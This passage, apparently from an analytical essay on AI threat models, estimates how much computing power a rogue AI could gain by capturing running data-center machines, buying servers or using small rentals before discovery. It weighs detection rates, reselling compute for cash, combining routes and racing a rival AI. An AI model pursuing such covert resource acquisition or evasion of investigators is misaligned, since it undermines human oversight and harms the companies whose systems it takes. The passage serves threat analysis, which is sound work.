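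An AI using half a gigawatt would gain another 0.07 gigawatt-years in seven weeks, more than twice what it could expect to gain before discovery at the overall intrusion rate. If intruders are usually found within days, the time a company takes to act could matter more than the time it takes to notice them.

### What the formula leaves out

The most important factor these figures omit is growth in the world's computing power. Suppose the total kept tripling every year, and each gigawatt-year were weighted by its share of that total, relative to the share the same capacity would provide today. The captured machines' yield by year 10 would fall from 0.30 to 0.08, and the purchase's would fall from 2.39 to about 0.01, even if its newer chips did four times as much work per gigawatt. For an AI competing with the rest of the world, the purchase would then never overtake the captured machines.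 Growth may well slow before year 10, which would make the purchase more valuable.

The AI's own resources could grow too. Based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of data center revenue, selling 0.28 gigawatt-years of computing would bring in about $6.7 billion, enough to buy servers for another 0.15 gigawatts. But the AI would need customers and somewhere to receive the money, which would give investigators more to find.

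An AI could also combine routes, for example by using small rentals to prepare a capture. But the yields can't simply be added together if discovering one attempt would expose the others. Suppose an AI had ordered a gigawatt and then also captured running machines. If anyone who discovered the capture also found the purchase, the purchase's combined detection rate would be 1.1, and its expected yield by year 10 would drop from 2.39 to 0.004. An AI with a promising purchase under way would therefore have a strong reason not to risk a capture.

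An AI that expected a rival AI to gain control first might accept a high risk of discovery to get computing power immediately. But the rival might already have taken the machines it wanted, or been caught, prompting every large company to search its own systems.

Finally, the usefulness of each route depends on the size of the AI's task. If a task needs 0.1 gigawatt-years, as much as Colossus 1 supplies in four months, an AI with captured machines has a 50 percent chance of finishing it and would take a little over eight months. An AI that buys its capacity has a 60 percent chance but would take just over five years. Small rentals would take as long as buying and succeed only 22 percent of the time. For a task ten times as large, the chance is 8 percent with captured machines and 55 percent with a purchase.
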